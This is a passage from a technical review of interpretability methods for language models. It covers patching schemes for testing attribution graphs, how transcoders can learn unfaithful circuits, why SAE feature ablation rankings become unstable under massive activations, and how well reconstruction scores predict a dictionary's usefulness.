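Testing a graph in the original network can count an effect twice, because a CLT feature writes to many layers. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the MLP output at layer 2 and 1 at layer 3, and that in the original network the rise at layer 2 causes the rise at layer 3. Adding both contributions during a run raises layer 3 by 2, with 1 added directly and 1 caused by the rise at layer 2.

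Constrained patching avoids this. The experimenter first computes the edited MLP outputs by taking the outputs from a normal run and adding only the change in the feature's contribution. During the test run, these fixed values replace the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers, so layer 3 rises by only 1. The original network then computes everything after the range, with its attention patterns frozen. The edit preserves the error inside the range, and later MLPs respond as they normally would.

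However, the fixed values also overwrite any reaction inside the range. If feature A at layer 1 excites feature B at layer 3, and the range runs to layer 5, the experiment can't show how B's change would have affected the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5. The result therefore depends on where the range ends. For their acronym case study, Ameisen and colleagues used whichever range suppressed the output most. This is a reasonable way to test whether an effect exists, but it exaggerates the effect's size.

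Iterative patching recomputes the features inside the range after each edit, so later features can respond. But these responses are the replacement model's predictions, and each round of encoding and decoding adds more error. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph because it is more precise. The library that Hanna and colleagues describe uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option. A study using the library should therefore report which method it used.

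### Why features went to negative multiples

Setting features to zero often changed the output too little to be useful, so Ameisen and colleagues often set them to negative multiples of their original strength. In their acronym example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". They reversed the sign of each group of related features. One group consisted of a single feature that promotes "A" as the second letter, and changing it had only a minor effect until they set it to −5 times its original strength.

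An intervention on the features may capture only part of the mechanism. The rest could be in the error terms, in similar features that the experimenter didn't edit, or in layers outside the intervention's range. Experiments that set a feature to a negative multiple of its original value don't measure its contribution to the original output. Reversing a feature's sign changes its value by twice the original amount, and setting it to −5 times its original value changes it by six times that amount, so the first-order effects are two and six times as large as the effect of ablation. Because a CLT feature is never negative, the edited activation may also be one that the network never produces.

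### Effects that the method guarantees

When attention is frozen, the effect of an intervention on feature A is almost certain to match the direct edge from A to feature B. The edge depends on the directions A writes and the direction B reads. The intervention changes the residual stream along those same written directions, and B reads the change in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the match is guaranteed if the patching range ends at the layer B reads from.

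Suppose a graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C making a word more likely. If suppressing A weakens B, that is little evidence for the graph. Better evidence would be that C also weakens and the word becomes less likely, because those effects depend on how the original MLPs react. The 0.72 correlation also includes pairs with direct edges, so it probably overstates how well the graphs predict these indirect effects.

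### A wrong mechanism with no error

An error node shows that the dictionary failed to reconstruct part of an MLP's output. A dictionary can also reproduce the output perfectly through a different computation from the one the MLP uses, and nothing in the graph would then indicate the difference.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a simple example. The original model takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each one, using two neurons per number:

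|xᵢ| = max(0, xᵢ) + max(0, −xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to p and outputs p:

p · max(0, λ p·x − b)

The original model has no such feature and treats p like any other input. With the illustrative values λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature has a strength of 1 when x = p, so it correctly outputs p and the error is zero. If the first number in x is then raised to 1.1, the original model outputs (1.1, 1, 1, 0, …), but the feature outputs (1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 0, …). A graph at p would therefore score perfectly and still be wrong about which inputs affect which outputs.

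Sparsity is part of the cause, because one memorized feature can replace three separate ones. In the toy model, memorization depended on the product of the sparsity pressure and the frequency of the repeated input. Penalizing the transcoder when its derivatives differed from the original's removed the memorized feature. Olah calls these results very preliminary, and they come from a single layer, but they show that low error doesn't guarantee the right mechanism.

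Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can also misrepresent a network's computation because their features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* trained CLTs on a toy network with a known logical circuit. The CLTs could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still match the network's behavior.

The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use makes such shortcuts cheap. For each feature, the penalty is proportional to

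tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where c is a constant, aᵢ is the feature's strength and ‖Dᵢ‖ is the length of all its output directions joined into one vector. If a feature writes to one layer, adding an equally long direction at a second layer multiplies the joined length by √2, so the penalty rises by at most 41%. A separate feature at the second layer, with the same strength and length, would double the total. Training can therefore favor an early feature that writes to both layers, even if the original network computes the later result from an intermediate step.

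The paper also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, where CLTs and per-layer transcoders sometimes suggested sharply different circuits for the same behavior. A researcher can't tell from the disagreement alone which circuit is right, but it is a reason for caution, especially when the CLT graph has the higher replacement score because its paths are shorter.

### Fidelity checks with open transcoders

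Researchers outside Anthropic can run these tests on open models. The package page for *circuit-tracer* lists per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion, and cross-layer transcoders for a few other models.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the Qwen-3 transcoders to study an AI agent's memory system, which extracts facts from conversations, decides whether to add, update or delete stored facts, and answers questions from them. For the 0.6B model, the replacement model's top token matched the original's 98.7% of the time. This rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 50%, because Ameisen and colleagues excluded confident predictions, whereas the memory prompts end partway through a fixed data format, which may make the next token easier to predict. An agreement rate is also informative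 only when the replacement model runs without the recorded errors, since adding them can guarantee a match.

Even when agreement was high, the features in the graphs did not always have a measurable effect. Mao and colleagues ablated the top ten features for each operation and compared the result with that of ablating random active features at the same layers and token position. The table gives the difference between the two ablations' effects on the probability of the model's original answer, in percentage points.

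| Operation | Qwen-3 0.6B | Qwen-3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts | 0.4 | 69.7 |
| Deciding what to do with them | 25.9 | 41.7 |
| Answering from memory | 1.2 | 37.4 |

For the 0.6B model, the differences for extracting and answering were statistically indistinguishable from zero. This shows that ten features from a graph can have no detectable effect even when the replacement model almost always predicts the same token as the original model. The model could still have a mechanism for either operation, since the computation could run through attention or many weaker features.

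*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested indirect effects more directly. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant". The graphs suggested that features for the planned word activate other features that promote the right article. Setting the planning features to zero reduced performance on examples that needed "an", and multiplying them by five improved it on examples the model had gotten wrong. Multiplying random features didn't help. The results were much weaker when the researchers froze the other features to allow only direct effects. This indicates that the planning features act partly through later features, something the method doesn't guarantee in advance.

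Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, applied circuit tracing to an image generator. They built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later succeeded. For ten of the experiments, people labeled the images without knowing which came from an intervention. Features chosen from a graph corrected a habitual color more often than the target feature did alone, and destroyed the object less often than features chosen because they were active at the same time. These comparisons with simpler ways to choose features are stronger evidence than a successful edit alone.

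### Graphs as hypotheses

The main defense of circuit tracing is that researchers test the graph in the original network before accepting it. Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as hypotheses that need such tests. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss a well-known example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Texas lead to the answer "Austin". When researchers replaced them with features for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". A wrong graph would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original network, so the test is partly independent of the CLT. Šekrst and Geld note that it is not fully independent, because the features being changed still come from the CLT.

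Other interventions support the separate pathways in a graph, although the graph doesn't predict exactly how the model combines them. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, which keeps the tens digit but changes the last digit to that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

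This defense covers only the claims that researchers test, and they may never form a hypothesis about a mechanism hidden in the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is coarse, because they usually change several features at once, check the direction of the effect, and choose the layers where it is largest.

A successful test can also be consistent with more than one mechanism. Suppose the original network computes B from A and then C from B, while the CLT graph has a direct edge from A to C. Suppressing A weakens C in both cases, so the intervention appears to confirm the graph. The experimenter would have to ablate B to distinguish the two mechanisms, but B is missing from the graph. Building a second graph with per-layer transcoders might reveal B.

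## Ranking features by the effect of ablating them

A dictionary can have thousands of features, so researchers often ablate them one at a time and study the ones whose removal has the largest effect. This assumes that a large effect reflects something the network uses. Delisle and Tan found that it can instead come from how one training run happened to arrange the dictionary's features.

They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features per token on a middle layer of each of ten language models, and repeated the training with different random seeds. To measure a feature's importance, they set its activation to zero in the reconstruction and recorded how much the loss rose compared with the unedited reconstruction. They then searched a dictionary trained with another seed for a matching feature, one whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's.

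If important features belong to the network, they should recur across runs more often than others do. In GPT-2, however, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Across five of the ten models, the average number without a match was 43.5 to 48 for the top 50 and 19 to 27 for a random 50. The problem is concentrated at the top of the ranking, as GPT-2's top 150 features had matches about as often as features in the dictionary as a whole.

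The effects were also suspiciously large. Ablating one of GPT-2's top 50 features raised the loss by 0.097 nats on average, more than the 0.081-nat increase from splicing in the whole reconstruction.

### Massive activations

The cause is massive activations, the extreme values at a few tokens that also distort FVU. Early MLP layers write these values into a few entries of the activation. There they help create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of the text's content.

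A few tokens with very long activation vectors can account for most of the variance because variance depends on squared length. If 1% of activations are 100 times as long as the rest and all point the same way, they account for about 99% of the variance. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component.

The network uses this direction. When Delisle and Tan replaced the activation's component along this direction with its average, Qwen-2.5-7B's loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4 nats. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the component with its average for the same token position did almost no harm, so in those models it carries little information beyond position.

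### How features rebuild one direction

A dictionary can reconstruct a single direction in infinitely many ways. Suppose a network holds the activation (12, 0, 0) at a massive token, and the dictionary may use two features. Three training runs could all reconstruct it perfectly:

| Run | Feature directions | Strengths | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 10 and 10 | 20 |
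| B | (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 10 and 10 | 20 |
| C | (1, 0, 0) | 12 | 12 |

In runs A and B, each feature points partly along the dominant direction and partly perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts cancel. The cosine between any feature from run A and any from run B is 0.36, so none match. TopK training doesn't favor one solution over the other, because it limits how many features are active but not how strong they are.

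Ablating the first feature in run A leaves (6, −8, 0). This halves the dominant component and adds a sideways component of −8 where the network had zero. Ablating both features leaves no sideways component, so the damage from ablating one feature depends on which other features the dictionary used to balance it. An error-preserving edit, which subtracts the feature from the real activation, also leaves (6, −8, 0) because the error here is zero.

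Delisle and Tan call features that share this job "tiles". Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the features in use, and at most 2.6% of a model's tiles had a match in another run. A few dictionaries also had a feature pointing almost directly along the dominant direction, as in run C. This kind of feature recurred in every run. At massive tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features had a noticeable component along the dominant direction.

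### Testing for broken cancellation

To find out which part of a top-50 feature's contribution raises the loss when removed, Delisle and Tan removed either the whole contribution, only the part along the dominant direction, or only the part outside it. In GPT-2, removing the whole contribution of each of the 50 features separately raised the loss by a total of 4.83 nats. The total was 4.71 nats when they removed only the parts outside the dominant direction, and 0.06 when they removed only the parts along it. Across GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, removing only the outside part produced 88% to 100% of the loss increase from removing the whole contribution.

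This rules out the simplest explanation, that ablating these features hurts because the network loses its dominant direction. It does not prove cancellation, because an ordinary feature would give the same result, since it lies almost entirely outside the dominant direction. The Gemma 2 models also scored slightly over 100%, even though their top features recur across runs.

A direct measure of cancellation is better evidence. If sⱼ is the sideways part of feature j's contribution, the measure is

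C = Σ‖sⱼ‖² / ‖Σ sⱼ‖²

with both numerator and denominator summed over tokens. C is 1 when the sideways parts are perpendicular to one another, and it grows as they cancel. For the features most aligned with the dominant direction, it ranged from 1.9 in Gemma 2 9B to 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Random sets of features of the same size gave 0.89 to 0.99.

The results of ablating the features together also fit this account, at least in Qwen. Removing all 141 of its aligned features raised the loss by 7.7 nats. Removing only their parts along the dominant direction raised it by 6.1 nats, and removing only the sideways parts raised it by 0.7. As a group, these features represent something the network relies on, but their individual ablation effects are mostly a product of the dictionary. The result was less clear in GPT-2, where removing the sideways parts still raised the loss more than removing the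 parts along the direction.

Other ways of ranking features have the same problem. When Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's features by mean ablation, only 4% of the top 50 had a match. Ranking by integrated gradients, the method used to find many feature circuits, gave 7%. Replacing a feature's strength with another positive value, only where the feature was already active, raised the figure to 83%. The same replacement gave only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B, so it isn't a dependable fix.

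### What the dominant direction hides in FVU

The same direction accounts for the Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs mentioned earlier, which explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside it. Let w be the direction's share of the variance. The errors along it and outside it are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add, and

FVU = w · FVU_along + (1 − w) · FVU_outside

In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, the error along the direction was less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term leaves

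FVU_outside ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.888% and the FVU is 0.037%. Dividing 0.037% by the remaining 0.112% gives the 33%. In GPT-2, an FVU of 0.44% corresponds to 14% outside the direction.

The approximation was within 0.2% of the measured ratio in these models, but it holds only if the dictionary reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly. A dictionary trained without massive activations may not do so. For one layer-7 Qwen-Scope dictionary, tested with the massive activations included, the formula predicts that the FVU outside the direction is about 345 times the total FVU, but the measured ratio was 175.

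### Correcting the ranking

Delisle and Tan's main fix is to subtract the activation's component along the dominant direction before training the SAE on the remainder. They add the component back to the reconstruction before the later layers run, so those layers still receive the signal that attention sinks depend on.

They leave an existing dictionary unchanged and drop from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.01. This removes 0.7% to 3.9% of the features in use. The table gives the percentage of features with a match in another run.

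| Network | Variance along the dominant direction | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50 after filtering | Top 50 after training without the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 95% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 47% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 66% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 63% | 6% | 90% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 58% | 87% | 96% | 93.5% |
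| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 58% | 92% | 92% | 94.5% |

Filtering also reduced the effects to a more believable size. The average effect of a top-50 feature in GPT-2 fell from 0.097 to 0.013 nats.

Training without the direction also improves the reconstruction, but the gain is large only in Qwen-2.5-7B. There, the error outside the direction fell by 34%, and the effect of splicing in the reconstruction fell by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. In the other models, that error fell by 0.8% to 4.9% and the splicing effect by 0.6% to 10.6%. A small part of the gain comes from the one extra number the method stores for each token.

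Another option is to penalize the sum of the strengths, which favors run C in the example because 12 is less than 20. Adding this penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAEs raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1% each. But in a separate set of GPT-2 runs with slightly different training settings, the same penalty weight left almost no features active.

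SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty already have this protection, and 95% to 100% of their top 50 features recurred in every model tested. The penalty that causes shrinkage therefore also discourages tiling. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, two newer designs without a penalty on activation strength, had the same problem as TopK.

Finding the same feature in another run does not prove that its ablation effect comes from the network rather than the dictionary. With the penalty, features partly aligned with the dominant direction still made up 73% of GPT-2's top 50, and their number in the dictionary rose from 65 to about 1,300. Most of them now recurred across runs, but different runs can converge on the same arrangement of canceling features.

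Patching is a more practical test of the corrected rankings. Delisle and Tan chose five features from each top 50 and copied their strengths from a sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number, while keeping the error term. An edit succeeded if it switched which of "is" and "are" the network rated more likely, and if there was no such switch when the strengths were copied from a control sentence in which only a noun other than the subject had changed.

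| Network | Original top 50 | Top 50 after filtering | After filtering, with the change doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9% | 49% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 32% | 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65% | 65% | 79% |

The original rankings were useless for this task in three of the four models. Filtering helped, but most edits at normal strength still failed. These failures are unsurprising, because the ranking came from loss on Wikipedia text and some of the number information probably lies in other features or in the error term. On a second task, predicting which of two people a sentence will name, filtering raised the success rate from 0.4% to 12% in GPT-2 but by only about two percentage points or less in the other models.

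### Where the problem is weak

The dominant direction holds less of the variance in the Gemma 2 models, and their most important features recur more often than average. The problem can also disappear between layers of the same network. In Pythia-1.4B, the direction holds 93% of the variance at layer 12, and 8% of the top 50 features had a match there. At the final layer it holds 11%, and 96% had a match without correction.

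In some networks, leaving out the first token is enough to shrink the direction's share of the variance, which falls from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. When Delisle and Tan left the first position out of the loss used for ranking, matches among GPT-2's top 50 rose from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, the direction still accounts for 99.7% of the variance without the first token.

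For public dictionaries, Delisle and Tan report the effect on FVU but not on rankings. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the typical FVU outside the direction was only 2% to 5% higher than the total FVU. Their ranking results come from dictionaries they trained themselves, which were much narrower than most public ones. Doubling the dictionary width in GPT-2 left the number of tiles almost unchanged, so a wider dictionary is not an obvious solution.

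### Does a matching feature have the same effect?

Even without massive activations, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee reproducible features. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, with limited training, reconstruction can appear converged while the feature directions learned from different seeds are barely more similar than random ones. Longer training made the directions more similar, but agreement on when features fire and what they do lagged behind.

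Features with matching directions can also differ in their effects. Delisle and Tan count two features as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7. At exactly 0.7, by the formula from Li's image-encoder study, the squared difference between the two features' contributions is at least 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the original's squared contribution, even if they always fire together. The match rates therefore measure how often directions recur, not how often ablation effects do. Delisle and Tan do offer some evidence on effects, since the agreement edits worked about equally well after they replaced the chosen features with their matches from another seed.

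Li tested the effects more systematically by training five SAEs in each of three settings, sampling 128 features from each SAE, and pairing every sampled feature with one partner in each of the other four. These SAEs used a penalty on strength, so tiling is unlikely to explain the failures.

| Encoder and layer | Pairs with similar effects | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|
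| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 (half as many features) | 70% | 368 of 640 |

Li found 512 strong matches at layer 6 of DINOv2, which are pairs with a cosine above 0.7 for both the directions they write and the directions that activate them. Of these, 208 still failed. The controls suggest the passes weren't accidental. No pairs passed when the second SAE had random fixed directions, and none of 4,608 passed when Li shuffled the partners among trained features.

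One possible reason for the failures is that a feature in one SAE is split into several in another. Li tested this by replacing the partner with a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features, fitted to reproduce the original feature's contribution. In the setting that already had the most passes, this raised the number of passes only from 1,790 to 1,852 of 2,560, so splitting explains few of the failures.

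Comparing at the edited layer predicted nearly all of these outcomes and is much faster. At DINOv2's layer 6, it added about 0.01 seconds per pair, while running the later layers took 1.08 seconds. But one pair differed by only 18% at the edited layer and by 45% at the output, on images Li had not used to select that pair. Small differences can grow in the later layers, so an important ablation still needs a test at the output.

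### Activation scores and intervention effects

Many studies avoid ablating every feature by ranking them on how their activity varies with a behavior. Guo and colleagues compared such scores with the effects of interventions on eleven tasks.

They illustrate the difference with Gemma 2 9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which the network gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose the example after seeing the results, so it shows only that such reversals happen.

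Activations alone can't show which entries affect the output. Suppose two entries of an activation are equal on every prompt, and the output copies the second. Regressing the output on the first entry gives a slope of 1, yet changing the first entry alone has no effect. The data would be identical if the output copied the first entry instead. Running prompts through a network shows how it responds to the combinations of activity that occur in them, while an intervention usually creates a new combination.

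Guo and colleagues express the gap between the change a linear regression predicts, ρ, and the intervention's first-order effect, α, as

ρ − α = s + c − q

The term s is the difference between the slope fitted across prompts and the network's average gradient, and it is zero if the output is linear. The term c covers everything that varies with the feature but that the edit doesn't change, and it accounts for the whole gap in the two-entry example. The term q is nonzero when the size of the edit correlates across prompts with the network's sensitivity to it, as can happen in an ablation. It is zero for steering by a fixed amount.

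The median first-order effect of steering was 2.8% to 4.6% of the regression slope for features chosen by the activation-based method. Among features chosen for having the steepest slopes, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times the measured steering effect.

For ablations, the regression predicted the correct sign in 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for the gradient. The regression scored below the 50% expected from guessing partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. It used only activity at the final token, and in GPT-2 and the Gemma models it predicted a zero or negligible effect for about a third of the selected features, nearly always because they never fired there. Averaging activity over all the tokens mostly fixed this, but the regression still overstated the effects.

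The choice of score also changes which features a researcher would study. In every model and task, sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient had larger ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression slope. They also outperformed sets chosen by the original activation-based method in three of the four models. The gradient is less reliable for large edits. When Guo and colleagues steered by five times a feature's maximum activation, the first-order estimate was off by more than half its own size for most of the features chosen by the activation-based method.

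Choosing features by gradient carries the risk that Delisle and Tan identified, because a gradient can accurately predict the damage from breaking a cancellation. When Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2 features by gradient times strength, only 12.5% of the top 50 had a match in another run. This risk probably affects Guo and colleagues' results less. They left the first token unedited, which avoids most massive activations in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and their other two networks were Gemma 2 models.

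## Whether sparsity and reconstruction scores predict usefulness

Researchers choosing among public dictionaries can usually compare them on L0 and a reconstruction score, such as FVU or loss recovered. One dominant direction can inflate the reconstruction score, but even a carefully measured score only weakly predicts how useful a dictionary will be. Poor reconstruction is a good reason to reject a dictionary, but among dictionaries that reconstruct reasonably well, the one with the best score is often no more useful than the others, and sometimes less useful.

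### How an unhelpful dictionary can score perfectly

Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature per token. It would have the best possible scores for sparsity and reconstruction, but no structure worth studying.

A dictionary can score well on both sparsity and reconstruction and still be a poor tool for causal experiments, as a two-dimensional example shows. If a dictionary has eight directions spaced evenly around a circle, one of them is always within 22.5 degrees of the activation. Using only that direction leaves an error of at most sin²(22.5°), or about 15%, of the activation's squared length. With 64 directions, the maximum is 0.24%, but each feature represents a narrow range of angles instead of a concept. Suppose the network stores one concept along each axis. The activations (3, 1) and (3,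 2) then get different features, although both contain the same amount of the horizontal concept. Ablating the one active feature removes nearly the whole activation, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two concepts.

A milder version of the problem affects real dictionaries, although nobody could fill a space of thousands of dimensions this way. Each active feature in a dictionary of 65,536 can carry up to two more bits of information than one in a dictionary of 16,384, because there are four times as many features to choose from. A wider dictionary can therefore reach a lower error at the same L0 without representing concepts any better. For this reason, Gao and colleagues consider comparing squared errors between dictionaries of different widths unfair.

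### Reconstruction and task scores in SAEBench

*SAEBench* is the largest comparison of reconstruction with other measures. It uses eight measures to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs have roughly 4,000 to 65,000 features and an L0 between 20 and 1,000.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the network predicts text with the reconstruction spliced in |
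| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature and then predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether a classifier can recognize a known concept from one to five features |
| Absorption | How often a general feature fails to fire because other features have taken over its job |
| RAVEL | Whether editing features changes one fact about a city, such as its country, and leaves other facts alone |
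| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology but keeps other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether ablating features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading clue, such as gender when it should predict profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating the features for one class harms the classifier for that class more than those for other classes |

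The clearest mismatch involves Matryoshka SAEs, which contain nested dictionaries. Training requires the first few thousand features to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger set that includes them, and so on. With fewer than 100 active features, these SAEs ranked fifth of seven on reconstruction, but in the usual range of L0 they scored best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Gated SAEs also recovered more of the loss than SAEs trained with p-annealing, but had more absorption.

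Reconstruction predicted usefulness better at the bottom of the ranking. The original ReLU design had the worst reconstruction, and every other design beat it on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. But wide ReLU SAEs with more than 200 active features were the best at recognizing a concept from a single feature.

Widening a dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 features also improved some scores and worsened others. Scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose, but absorption and SCR got worse for most designs. A likely reason for the worse results is feature splitting, in which a general feature breaks up into several specific ones, so no small group of features contains the whole concept.

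No single L0 is best for every metric. Sparser dictionaries were often easier to interpret, but TPP and RAVEL scores were better with more than 400 active features, far above the usual range. *SAEBench* suggests 50 to 150 as a compromise. These results come mainly from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and the advantage of Matryoshka dictionaries on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M.

### Recovering known features

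Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial activations. Each activation had 100 entries and was the sum of about 20 features from a known set of 3,200. The SAEs also had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so they had enough capacity to represent the true features.

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 true features. Only 3 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK feature, while the plain TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

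In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered only 7–9%. An explained variance of 71% corresponds to an FVU of 29%, which is within the range of the public suites compared earlier.

Nearly all the features that the SAEs recovered were among the most common. So few features could account for so much of the variance because, by the formula that generated the data, the most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all feature occurrences. An SAE can therefore get a respectable score while missing nearly all the rare features. If an experimenter is studying a rare concept, its features may lie entirely in the error term.

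The paper also tested the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark whose features are correlated. In the table, "match" is the average cosine between each true feature and the closest learned one.

| Design | Explained variance, 20 active | Match, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | Match, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 90% | 0.64 | 95% | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 84% | 0.44 | 89% | 0.50 |
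| BatchTopK | 80% | 0.32 | 89% | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 77% | 0.31 | 84% | 0.38 |

With 20 active features, ranking the SAE designs by explained variance gives exactly the same order as ranking them by matches, and with 100 the two orders are nearly the same. Explained variance was therefore a good guide here to which SAE had found more features. It didn't show how many each had found, and the paper emphasizes how low the matches are despite the high explained variance. Matryoshka SAEs came last, although they had the best scores on most of the SAEBench measures.

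### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

For real activations, the paper used the three partly random baselines described earlier: a frozen encoder, a frozen decoder, and a decoder whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. If a test measures whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, a fully trained SAE should do much better on it than all three baselines. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

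| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder frozen | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Encoder frozen | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the SAE with the decoder kept near its random start scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one.

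These results weaken the case for treating a good score as proof of meaningful features, but they don't show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones. The paper's summary compares the trained SAE with the best baseline on each test, but no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. Across layers, models and designs, the trained SAE did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. It did better in all 30 on explained variance, so reconstruction separated trained SAEs from the baselines more reliably than the task scores did.

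The baselines are also only partly random. Both versions with a constrained decoder have a fully trained encoder. A decoder direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to it, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered explained variance from 79% to 69% but the RAVEL score only from 0.73 to 0.68. Even at 0.95, the cosine to the learned direction can be 0.31.

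Some RAVEL comparisons carry little information. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it preserves the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, every SAE, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so the near-tie may mean only that none of the edits worked.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

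Another way to judge a dictionary is to compare it with methods that don't need one. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) does this for probing, which means training a classifier on a network's activations. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline appeared on a front page, and ran most of their tests on Gemma 2 9B.

Kantamneni and colleagues built SAE probes from the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The alternatives were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, trained directly on the activations. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They then asked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the test score. This design avoids training many SAE probes and reporting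 whichever does best on the test data.

With plentiful data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes didn't help when training examples were scarce or when one class was rare, although the procedure chose them for up to 40 tasks. In direct comparisons, they did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. For example, one feature's score for recognizing the phrase "living room" fell from 0.99 in English to 0.64 (0.5 is guessing) when the researchers translated the text into French.

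In their experiments, probes worked better with less sparse dictionaries, and width made little difference. They also compared eight SAE designs from October 2023 to December 2024, a period in which reconstruction at a given sparsity improved steadily. Probing improved slightly with newer designs, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. A post about the study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, therefore warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks researchers care about.

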